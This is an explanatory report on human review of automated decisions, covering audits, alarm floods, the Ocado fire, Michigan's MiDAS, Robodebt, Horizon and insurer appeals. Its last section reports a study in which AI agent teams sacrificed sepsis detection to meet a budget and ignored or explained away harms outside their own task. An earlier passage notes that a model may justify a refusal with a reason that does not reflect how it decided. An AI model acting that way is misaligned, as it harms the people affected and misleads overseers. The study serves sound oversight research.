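These findings support using a well-chosen exception queue rather than requiring a person to approve everything. Nearly a third of the software's answers in the insurer's queue of 200 are wrong, compared with fewer than 4% across all 5,000 claims, so the queue's reviewers see errors throughout the day.

Better software still helps, even if it makes reviewers less alert. Suppose one program gets 500 of every 1,000 cases wrong and reviewers miss 7% of the errors, or 35. If a better program gets only ten wrong and reviewers miss 30% of them, they miss three.

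People also pay less attention when they trust the software. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not prevent it. A reviewer who also answers the telephone is therefore a weaker safeguard than one who only reviews.

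Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, performance was better in normal operation but worse when the automation failed and people had to take over. The benefit was more consistent than the harm. The average correlation was 0.51 for normal operation and −0.34 for taking over, on a scale from −1 to 1. The harm was most likely once the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, which they consider essentially unpredictable. An operator should probably take the direction of the effect seriously and measure its size among its own staff.

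### When a reviewer would do more good as an auditor

If reviewers catch so few errors, a company may gain more by having them audit. Suppose a reviewer spends the day approving finished answers, 99% of which are right. At 9.6 minutes each, the reviewer gets through 50 answers a day, with an average of one error every two days. If the reviewer misses 30% of errors, they correct about one every three days.

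Suppose the same person fully examines random claims that the software settled alone, at 30 minutes each, or 16 a day. If a single fault makes 1% of the 4,800 daily automatic decisions wrong, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing an example within 19 working days. Repairing the fault then prevents 48 errors a day, while the approving reviewer would have corrected about seven over the whole 19 days.

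Audits do better in this comparison because the errors share a cause that somebody can fix. When errors are unrelated, audits measure the error rate but prevent few errors. A person should still approve decisions where one mistake can do grave harm, such as refusals of surgery, and somebody still has to settle the claims that the software could not finish. If the insurer moves one of its four reviewers to audits, the other three have 7.2 minutes per exception instead of 9.6, which may be worthwhile if many of those exceptions need only a signature.

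### Alarm floods

In a control room, the same mismatch between work and capacity can develop within minutes. An alarm tells the operator that something needs action. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the accepted limits from international and industry guidance:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
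| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. In practice, it begins at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. The limit on the average alarm rate comes from an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, act on it and see the plant respond. Over eight hours that allows 48 alarms, close to the 50 exceptions that each of the insurer's reviewers receives. The IChemE Safety Centre developed its targets for large plants with central control rooms, and advises other industries to adjust them.

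On 24 July 1994 an explosion struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the control room received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. A person who spent ten seconds reading each alarm would have read only 66 of them and had no time left to address the cause.

Operators can also learn to ignore alarms during ordinary running. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant where explosions in 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day. That rate, two or three every ten minutes, is too low to be a flood but is above the target if one operator handles them all. During one incident the plant produced 8,500 alarms at about 12 a minute, which implies that the incident lasted nearly 12 hours.

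Every alarm in a flood may be correct. One failed pump can cause low flow, a falling tank level and a rising temperature, each with its own alarm. More accurate sensors would not help, so the plant has to reduce the number of alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with alarms that repeat often and needlessly. If the rate stays high, a team should review every alarm. It can test its proposed changes on the past month's records before making them. The centre expects about 80% of alarms to have low priority and only 5% high, because an operator cannot prioritize every alarm.

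HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises that operators should have enough time to carry out a defined response before the plant's condition gets worse. Knight Capital's 97 warning e-mails had no defined response. At an unstaffed site, the response time must include the journey. If a technician lives 40 minutes away and a tank will overflow in 20, an alarm on their phone cannot prevent the spill. The 2024 edition of EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems, added material on remote sites, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

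HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits an ordinary safety alarm and a person's response to it with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, even if the alarm is well designed. If a dangerous condition arises once a year, plant managers should still expect the response to fail about once a decade. An alarm credited with a larger reduction must meet the stricter standards for safety systems.

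### The Ocado fire

In February 2019 a fire destroyed the online grocer Ocado's robotic warehouse in Andover, in southern England. Hundreds of robots travelled across the top of two storage grids, each about 120 metres long and 80 metres wide, collecting customers' shopping. Ocado had not designed the grids for people to enter.

The fault in a battery-charging unit set fire to a robot's plastic lid, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs what happened next. It gives no clock time for the emergency call, so the final time in this table is an estimate based on the intervals it reports.

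| Time | Event | Minutes since ignition |
|---|---|---|
| 01:41 | The fire starts | 0 |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees it | 34 |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers come on | 45 |
| Before the call | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, then on again | Unknown |
| About 02:45 | Staff call the fire service | About 60 |

The warehouse's air-sampling system, meant to detect fires early, did not detect this one. A failed detector looks the same as a working one that has found no fire, and Bainbridge had asked in 1983 who would notice when an alarm system stopped working. Investigators later watched the ignition on Ocado's security footage, but the cameras had not triggered an alarm, and the fire burned for 34 minutes before an engineer saw it.

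The staff then made things worse. They tried to put out the fire themselves and did not call the fire service for about half an hour. They also turned off the sprinklers, which were meant to hold a fire in check until firefighters arrived, and the fire grew significantly during the five minutes the sprinklers were off. The report does not explain why staff did this. As at Knight Capital, people trying to fix a fault disabled something that was limiting the damage.

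Firefighters from seven services fought the fire over four days but could not reach its centre, and the building was a total loss. The fire cost Ocado £100 million, according to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*.

An earlier call might not have saved the warehouse. In its follow-up, *Presentation* (2019), Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority lists the late call and the sprinkler shutdown as contributory factors, but finds it hard to see how anyone could have prevented the loss. The fire service was reviewing its own performance as well as Ocado's, so it had an interest in concluding that its firefighters could not have done better.

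If the sprinklers had triggered an automatic call to the fire service, it would have gone out about 20 minutes before staff called. It would have worked despite the failed air-sampling system, because the sprinklers came on anyway. Ocado could also have required staff to call the fire service before fighting a fire, and to leave the sprinklers running until the fire service told them otherwise. Such rules are useful because someone who has just found a fire at two in the morning has little time to think.

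### Designing the reviewers' work

A manager cannot judge a reviewer by how often they overrule the software, because an override rate of 1% might mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewer approves nearly everything. Planting a few cases with known errors helps show which is true. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%. As in tests of an automated checker, the planted errors should resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove them before they affect a customer.

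Planting errors does less to make people more attentive. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets. Working in pairs and forcing people to answer more slowly did not help. Only one remedy reduced misses: short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. It also led to more false alarms. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. An insurer could therefore run a short practice session with many errors and immediate feedback, and tell reviewers that it is practice.

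Giving reviewers an undo button is a less expensive remedy. In another experiment, searchers who could correct their last answer caught mistakes they had made by responding too quickly. An insurer could hold each decision for a few minutes before sending it, so that the reviewer has time to change it.

The software could also show reviewers the relevant documents and policy terms, but withhold its recommendation until they have recorded their own judgement. Every disagreement then gets a second look. The 18 experiments give this method some support, because people had more trouble when automation chose the action than when it only analysed the information. But it takes longer than approving an answer. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which computer advice made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer. An insurer might reserve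 the method for costly decisions and a random sample of the others.

To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if manual running was impractical. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. An insurer can arrange practice more safely than a plant can, by giving each reviewer a few ordinary claims to settle from start to finish. If it picks these claims at random and also records the software's answers, the claims can serve as holdouts too. People who watch a mostly quiet screen should change tasks about every half hour. Claims reviewers, who open a new file every few minutes, may not need to switch so often.

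The insurer also has to match the volume of work to the reviewers' capacity:

maximum cases per day = reviewer minutes per day / (minutes per exception × share referred)

If the four reviewers each have six hours a day for exceptions, they have 1,440 minutes in total. At 20 minutes per exception and a referral rate of 4%, the insurer can process at most 1,440 / (20 × 0.04) = 1,800 claims a day, however fast the software is. To process 5,000, the insurer needs just over 11 reviewers, or software that can correctly settle more of the difficult claims.

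Until then, the reviewers can properly handle 72 of the day's 200 exceptions. The insurer can slow its intake or make the other 128 customers wait, and their complaints will at least make the shortage obvious. If it lets the software decide those claims, nobody has to wait, but about 38 of the decisions will be wrong at the error rate in the earlier example.

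## Learning of errors from the people they affect

A customer may be the first person able to recognise an error that got past the software, alarms and reviewers. For example, someone accused of hiding wages knows which weeks they worked, but the software has only the employer's report. Complaints and appeals are therefore often an operator's last chance to learn of such an error.

Appeals reveal only some of an automated system's errors. To appeal, a wrongly refused customer has to read the refusal letter, suspect a mistake, know that an appeal is possible, find evidence and send it before the deadline. If 60% of the people who reach each of these five steps complete it, fewer than 8% of wrongly refused customers appeal.

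### Why a low reversal rate proves little

Suppose an insurer's software refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. One hundred customers appeal, and the insurer correctly reverses 60 of the refusals. The manager sees a reversal rate of 60 / 10,000, or 0.6%, which looks excellent even though 10% of the refusals were wrong. The other 940 errors, or 94%, stay hidden.

The 60% success rate among appeals overstates the error rate because wrongly refused customers were more likely to appeal. If the 40 refusals upheld on appeal were right, 6% of wrongly refused customers appealed, compared with 40 / 9,000, or 0.4%, of rightly refused ones, a more than 13-fold difference. Appeals, like targeted audits, are therefore an efficient way to find individual errors, but measuring the error rate requires a random audit.

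The number of reversals can also change while the error rate stays the same. If the insurer prints the appeal form on the back of every refusal and twice as many people appeal, reversals rise to about 120. If it moves the form to a web page that is hard to find, reversals fall. A manager whose bonus depends on a low reversal rate therefore has a reason to make the form hard to find.

### Appeals against American health insurers

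KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, collects figures that resemble this example. Its *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance, and counts claims for treatment already received. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private Medicare plans, mostly for older people, and counts requests for approval before treatment.

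| | Invented example | HealthCare.gov claims, 2024 | Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | About 85 million | 4.1 million |
| Share appealed | 1% | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 60% | 34% | 81% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all refusals | 0.6% | 0.1% | 9.3% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody appealed | 940 | Unknown | Unknown |

The HealthCare.gov figures cover in-network claims, which come from doctors and hospitals that have a contract with the insurer. They leave out claims that the insurer refused at first but paid after someone resubmitted them, so some mistakes get corrected without an appeal. The Medicare figures include partial refusals and partial successes.

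The success rate of appeals is not an error rate in either market. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the first request lacked a document, so the original decision may have been reasonable. The figures also include both human and software decisions. Medicare patients left about 3.6 million refusals unappealed. If only one in ten of those was wrong, about 360,000 errors would have gone unappealed, nearly as many as the 380,000 refusals that appeals overturned.

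Newer figures are less informative. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), large insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% on HealthCare.gov. But insurers do not have to publish how many appeals they received, so a reported success rate of 0% may mean that an insurer rejected every appeal or received none. The newer Medicare Advantage figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so the drop from 81% to 67% is not evidence of a change.

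The Medicare rate may be higher partly because outside review is automatic. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to consider the appeal carefully. In the other two markets, patients have to request outside review themselves, and many don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

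### How Michigan's software found fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could detect suspected fraud, decide the case and collect the penalty. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by claimants, describes how the system worked. One contractor had recommended automation partly because staff considered fraud findings too punitive and were reluctant to make them. If staff had still been deciding cases, that reluctance might have prevented some of the errors that followed.

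Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment and an intentional false statement or omission. MiDAS looked for the overpayment by comparing benefit records with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the software spread the wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would assign $500 to every week, so the worker would seem to have hidden $4,000 in wages.

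The software could not determine intent, so it relied on a questionnaire that asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. Anyone who chose "I needed the money" as the reason was guilty of fraud under the program's rules, even if they had denied intent. People who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, were guilty by default.

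Many people had little chance to reply. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact got a generic e-mail telling them to check their online account, with no mention of fraud. MiDAS also reviewed claims up to six years old, so notices went to people who had stopped collecting benefits long before and had no reason to log in. Other claimants got a letter at their last known address. If the post office returned it, the agency did not update the record, and MiDAS kept sending letters to the same address.

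After a default finding, the software sent two notices with the same title and form number, often under different case numbers. One explained the supposed overpayment, and the other accused the person, without giving reasons, of intentionally misleading the agency. A person who missed the 30-day appeal deadline owed the overpayment, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest of 1% a month. The agency could take the debt from tax refunds and wages.

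The agency charged the lead plaintiff $7,095 for overpayment and a $28,380 penalty because she had not answered a questionnaire, then withdrew the fraud finding in 2017. Someone had opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the decision, so the agency's records would have suggested that she knew about the accusation. She said she did not see the questionnaire, and a log of visits can't show whether a person noticed one message among many.

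MiDAS may also have lacked evidence that the agency already had. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records obtained by the Detroit Free Press that point to a major fault in importing data.

Meanwhile, the figure managers could see most easily, the agency's penalty and interest fund, grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Some of that growth may have had other causes, but uncontested false accusations would have looked like successful enforcement.

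### What Michigan's reviews found

Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped automatic fraud decisions that August, after 22 months. Its later reviews produced three error rates. The first comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), and the other two from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

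| Review | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, late 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, cases the computer resolved | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, cases it passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final review covered people who had not appealed, and it reversed 43,928 fraud findings. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the same period. Even if all those appeals succeeded, they corrected about one in ten of the findings now known to be wrong.

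Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. They might still have owed the money back, though not the penalty. An 85% reversal rate therefore does not mean that 85% of the accused had been paid correctly.

The 85% and the 44% come from different kinds of cases, so they do not show that a human investigator halves the error rate. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant. The reviewers reversed every finding that rested on a failure to respond, which raised the reversal rate wherever such findings were common. It is also unclear which cases were actually automatic. The final review classified 64% of its cases as automatic, but the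 U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan mentions an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of fraud findings might have resulted from what an earlier group of plaintiffs called auto-adjudication.

The figures do show that sending cases to a person was not enough, since 44% is still a terrible error rate. Staff could decide a case using the same decision trees as the software. They also relied on the same averaged wages, which accounted for 72% of reversals in an interim count of the staff cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An investigator who starts from the software's false premise is likely to repeat its error. (The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, so some of the people may in fact have been overpaid.)

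Michigan gave people a right to appeal, first to the agency and eventually to the state courts. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that two supervisors were immune from the lawsuit, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. It ruled this way because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the agency took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, but they were a poor way to find out whether the software was right.

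### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australia made a similar mistake with a scheme later known as Robodebt. It began as a pilot in 2015 and looked for welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

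Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stops work and receives benefits for the other 16 fortnights of the year. The student correctly reports no income for those 16. In this simplified example, benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging implies |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |
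| Income in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$175 |
| Overpayment over 16 fortnights | A$0 | A$2,800 |

The scheme also added a 10% "recovery fee", bringing the total to A$3,080. Checking the annual income against the tax records would not reveal the error, because the income figure is correct.

This was not a rare case. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes an analysis for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. The analysis found that almost nobody who worked had completely stable earnings, and that many people received benefits for only part of the year.

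Before Robodebt, the department also matched tax and benefit records, but a compliance officer reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the recipient and employer for more information. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that Robodebt dropped this review and required recipients to disprove the debt. If they did not reply, or the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed they owed the money.

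This saved the department a lot of work by moving it to people who were less able to do it. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some recipients needed payslips that were years old. For certain periods the letters gave no telephone number, and they did not explain why or how the debt had arisen, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Recipients who didn't know about the averaging could hardly point out that it was wrong.

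The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

### Why the warnings did not stop Robodebt

In December 2014, before the scheme started, the department's in-house lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law, which required the department to use the income a person actually received in each fortnight. The government went ahead without changing the law.

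Recipients' appeals to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal then produced hundreds more warnings. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in the circumstances in about 114. The tribunal therefore questioned averaging in about 79% of these decisions. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Professor Carney, ruled that the method itself was unlawful. Carney had asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing, but the department did not attend, and its written reply left two of the questions unanswered.

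Appeals had exposed the error, but the department used each decision to correct only one person's debt. In later cases it did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling, and it kept averaging on the grounds that not every member had rejected the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not cite them.

The department could have challenged the rulings at the tribunal's second level, which usually published its decisions. Its lawyers found no legal error. In May 2018, one recommendation against a challenge gave another reason, that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". By not challenging, the department lost only a single debt with each ruling and avoided a public loss that could have ended the scheme.

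The rulings also did not reach the people who needed them. The Royal Commission found that nobody had told the department's head about them. The manager of the appeals branch had not read the key ruling, and testified that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily. That is about 33 decisions per employee per year, and staff did not need to read them all, because the 545 decisions on averaging came to fewer than 80 a year. A clerk could have found the pattern by recording the reason for each reversal.

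An outside investigation failed too. Public criticism led the department to pause the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found, on the balance of probabilities, that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, but it considered the admissible evidence too weak for a criminal prosecution.

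In September 2019, two and a half years after Carney's ruling, the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of averaging did not comply with the law. Averaging stopped shortly afterwards. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the commissioner's observations included "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. Better software would not have solved that problem, but publishing the tribunal's decisions would have made the concealment much harder.

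### Complaints that the Post Office disbelieved

The British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon around 2000. Many subpostmasters, the people who ran local branches, complained that the system showed shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office generally treated the figures as correct and demanded that subpostmasters make up the difference. Courts convicted hundreds of them of theft, fraud or false accounting based on Horizon data. In December 2019 the High Court in London found that bugs in the system had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts.

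The subpostmasters had noticed the errors early, but the Post Office judged their reports against the records they were disputing. An operator should check a disputed figure against separate evidence, such as bank deposits or a physical count of cash and stock. It should also consider whether the complaints fit the pattern a system fault would produce. One unexplained shortfall may well be due to a dishonest or careless employee, but hundreds of similar reports from unconnected branches are better explained by a fault in the system.

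### Which lessons apply to AI

MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules, and Horizon kept accounts, so none of the three was AI in the modern sense. Their error rates don't show how often a language model would misjudge a benefit claim, and a good model might well have identified a student's income as seasonal.

The lessons about notices, deadlines and the burden of proof still apply, because they concern what happens after the decision. A person who never receives a letter can't correct the decision, however the software reached it, and neither can an operator that treats silence as agreement.

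Finding everyone affected by an error may be harder with AI. If a fixed rule wrongly averages one student's income, the operator can search for every decision that used the rule. A language model may misread one letter and correctly read another that says nearly the same thing. It may also justify a refusal with a convincing reason that does not reflect how it reached the decision, which could discourage people from appealing. After a successful appeal, the operator may have to re-examine all similar cases, or a random sample of them, to see how far the error extends.

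KFF notes that new AI tools may also help patients and doctors challenge refusals. If they do, appeals and reversals could rise sharply while the insurers' error rate stays the same. Operators will then need enough reviewers to handle the appeals.

### Making complaints useful

A refusal should give the fact or assumption that decided the case, in terms the recipient can check. The student can spot the mistake in "We assumed that you earned A$500 in every fortnight", but not in "Our records show a discrepancy". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain in plain language how their automated decisions work, publish the rules for experts to examine, and give people a clear path to a review. An operator should also confirm that important notices arrive. If a letter is returned, the operator should look for another address before counting the days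 to a deadline.

Appealing should be easy, with a telephone number to call and a person who can correct obvious mistakes. This will bring in more weak appeals, but the cost may be modest. In the example of 10,000 refusals, suppose a simpler form increases appeals from 100 to 500 and reversals from 60 to 240. If each appeal costs $50 to examine, the insurer spends another $20,000 to correct 180 more errors. That is about $111 per error, which is cheap if a wrong refusal costs the customer thousands of dollars. The Royal Commission also recommended that the welfare agency generally not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, since an appeal is less useful to a person who has already lost the money.

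When the people affected by errors can report them, there can be a strong case for removing routine review of low-stakes decisions. A shop that automatically rejects some refund requests, explains why and corrects mistakes within a day may serve its customers better than one that makes everybody wait for a clerk. The case is weaker when people are ill, frightened or unlikely to receive notice of the decision, because those who most need a correction may be least able to ask for one.

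The operator then has to pool similar complaints. For each disputed decision, it should record the rule, data source, software version and outcome. If 30 of the 60 reversals involve the same rule, one person should see all 30 and have the authority to suspend that rule. Staff who answer the phone also need a way to report patterns, because many people who complain never file a formal appeal.

Finally, the operator should correct the error for everyone it affected, including people who never complained. If the rule behind those 30 reversals decided 500 refusals, the insurer should re-examine all 500. Australia eventually cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid the money. Michigan reopened tens of thousands of cases that nobody had appealed, but it had trouble reaching people. In October 2016 it mailed one woman a new decision, and the letter came back as undeliverable, as several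 earlier ones had. By then the agency had collected nearly $6,000 from her wages and tax refund, so it could have tried to reach her through her employer.

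## Setting responsibilities, targets and records so that failures surface

Michigan's penalty fund grew as its errors piled up, and a company can create the same problem for itself through the figures it rewards.

### Rewards that discourage checking

The insurer that receives 5,000 claims a day and refers 200 of them to reviewers has a straight-through rate of 96%. If a manager's bonus depends on raising that rate, the quickest way to earn it is to let the software decide those 200 as well. The rate then rises to 100%, but the 54 errors a day that the reviewers used to correct now reach customers and don't affect the bonus.

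The same bonus discourages audits. If the insurer holds out 50 random claims a day for a person to handle, the straight-through rate falls by one percentage point. A manager who is one point short of the target at the end of a quarter can reach it by suspending the audits. The insurer should therefore count the held-out claims as automatic when it calculates the rate.

Rewarding the use of AI tools causes similar trouble. An engineer who spends an hour checking an agent's work uses fewer tokens (the units of text AI suppliers charge for) than one who starts another task. At Amazon, an employee-built leaderboard called KiroRank scored staff on their use of the company's AI coding platform. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes reports that employees ran trivial tasks to climb the rankings. Amazon had told them usage would not affect performance reviews, but several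 feared managers were watching anyway.

Amazon closed KiroRank, its internal AI leaderboard, on May 29, 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's announcement said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated* reports that employees suspected it was closed because it was too easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste, and that some admitted to cheating.

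A company might reasonably reward AI use for a few months while people learn. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that most people will not try something new without an incentive, and Meta's chief technology officer has said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and became five to ten times as productive. But token counts measure only how much AI people used. An employee-built leaderboard at Meta recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days among about 85,000 workers, or roughly 700 million each, and nobody could tell from that figure how much of the work was correct.

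### Klarna brings people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight in organising customer service and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting staff so that customers could always reach a person.

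Klarna's 2024 announcement also included measures of quality. It reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that they resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. All of these figures can look good while some of the answers are wrong. A customer who gets a quick, polite and incorrect answer about a refund may give it full marks, then find out weeks later that no money is coming. Having someone who knows the refund rules check a random sample of conversations would have directly tested whether the answers were correct.

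Neither the announcement nor the interview included an audited error rate, so it is hard to say how far quality had fallen. Klarna changed course by giving customers an alternative to the assistant, but it continued to automate. In late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

### Pairing throughput with errors

An operator can make a bad trade visible by reporting throughput beside the audited error rate. For the insurer whose manager stopped referring claims, the report would look like this:

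| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled per day | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Straight-through rate | 96% | 100% |
| Audited error rate | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Wrong decisions per day | 126 | 180 |

The audit has to cover every decision that goes out, including those a reviewer approved, and it has to run for longer than a month. At 50 audits a day, a month of 21 working days gives 1,050 audits. If 26 of them find errors, the estimated error rate is 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 3.6%. For an 80% chance of telling the two rates in the table apart, each period needs about 4,000 audits, which take 80 working days. A bonus tied to the monthly error rate would therefore mostly reward luck. It is better to pay the throughput bonus only if the team completed all its audits and the error rate over a longer period stayed below the break-even rate. The auditors should report to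 someone whose pay does not depend on throughput.

Detection delay belongs in the same report, but it is harder to measure fairly. The operator can record when each fault began and when someone noticed it. Undetected faults have no entry, so the average delay looks short until someone finds an old one. If a team finds a fault that began 200 days ago, its average gets worse even though finding the fault was good work.

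The operator can reduce this problem by planting harmless test faults and timing how long people take to find them. It can also record who found each real fault. If the company's own checks used to find 30% of known faults and now find 60%, customers are discovering a smaller share of them first. That is a good sign even if the total number of recorded faults has risen.

### When every agent does only its own part

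Someone also has to act on these figures. Knight Capital's 97 warning e-mails went to a group of employees, none of whom had the job of responding. In a recent experiment on this problem, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of agents, made up of one manager and eight programmers, on the same jobs. All the agents ran on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each programmer.

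One job was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the scenario, treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. Software that stayed within budget would miss at least half the cases. The experiment tested which target the agents would give up.

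The other programming job was a news recommender, with targets for page views and for avoiding misinformation that also conflicted. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points the ordinary team's safety score was below the single agent's:

| Claude model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
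|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from a team's results on another job.

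To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had a model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. An agent that noticed a problem outside its own part might ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across all the models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the team. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points.

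The next table gives the average improvement on the sepsis job from several changes to the team:

| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Named safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 32 | 62% |

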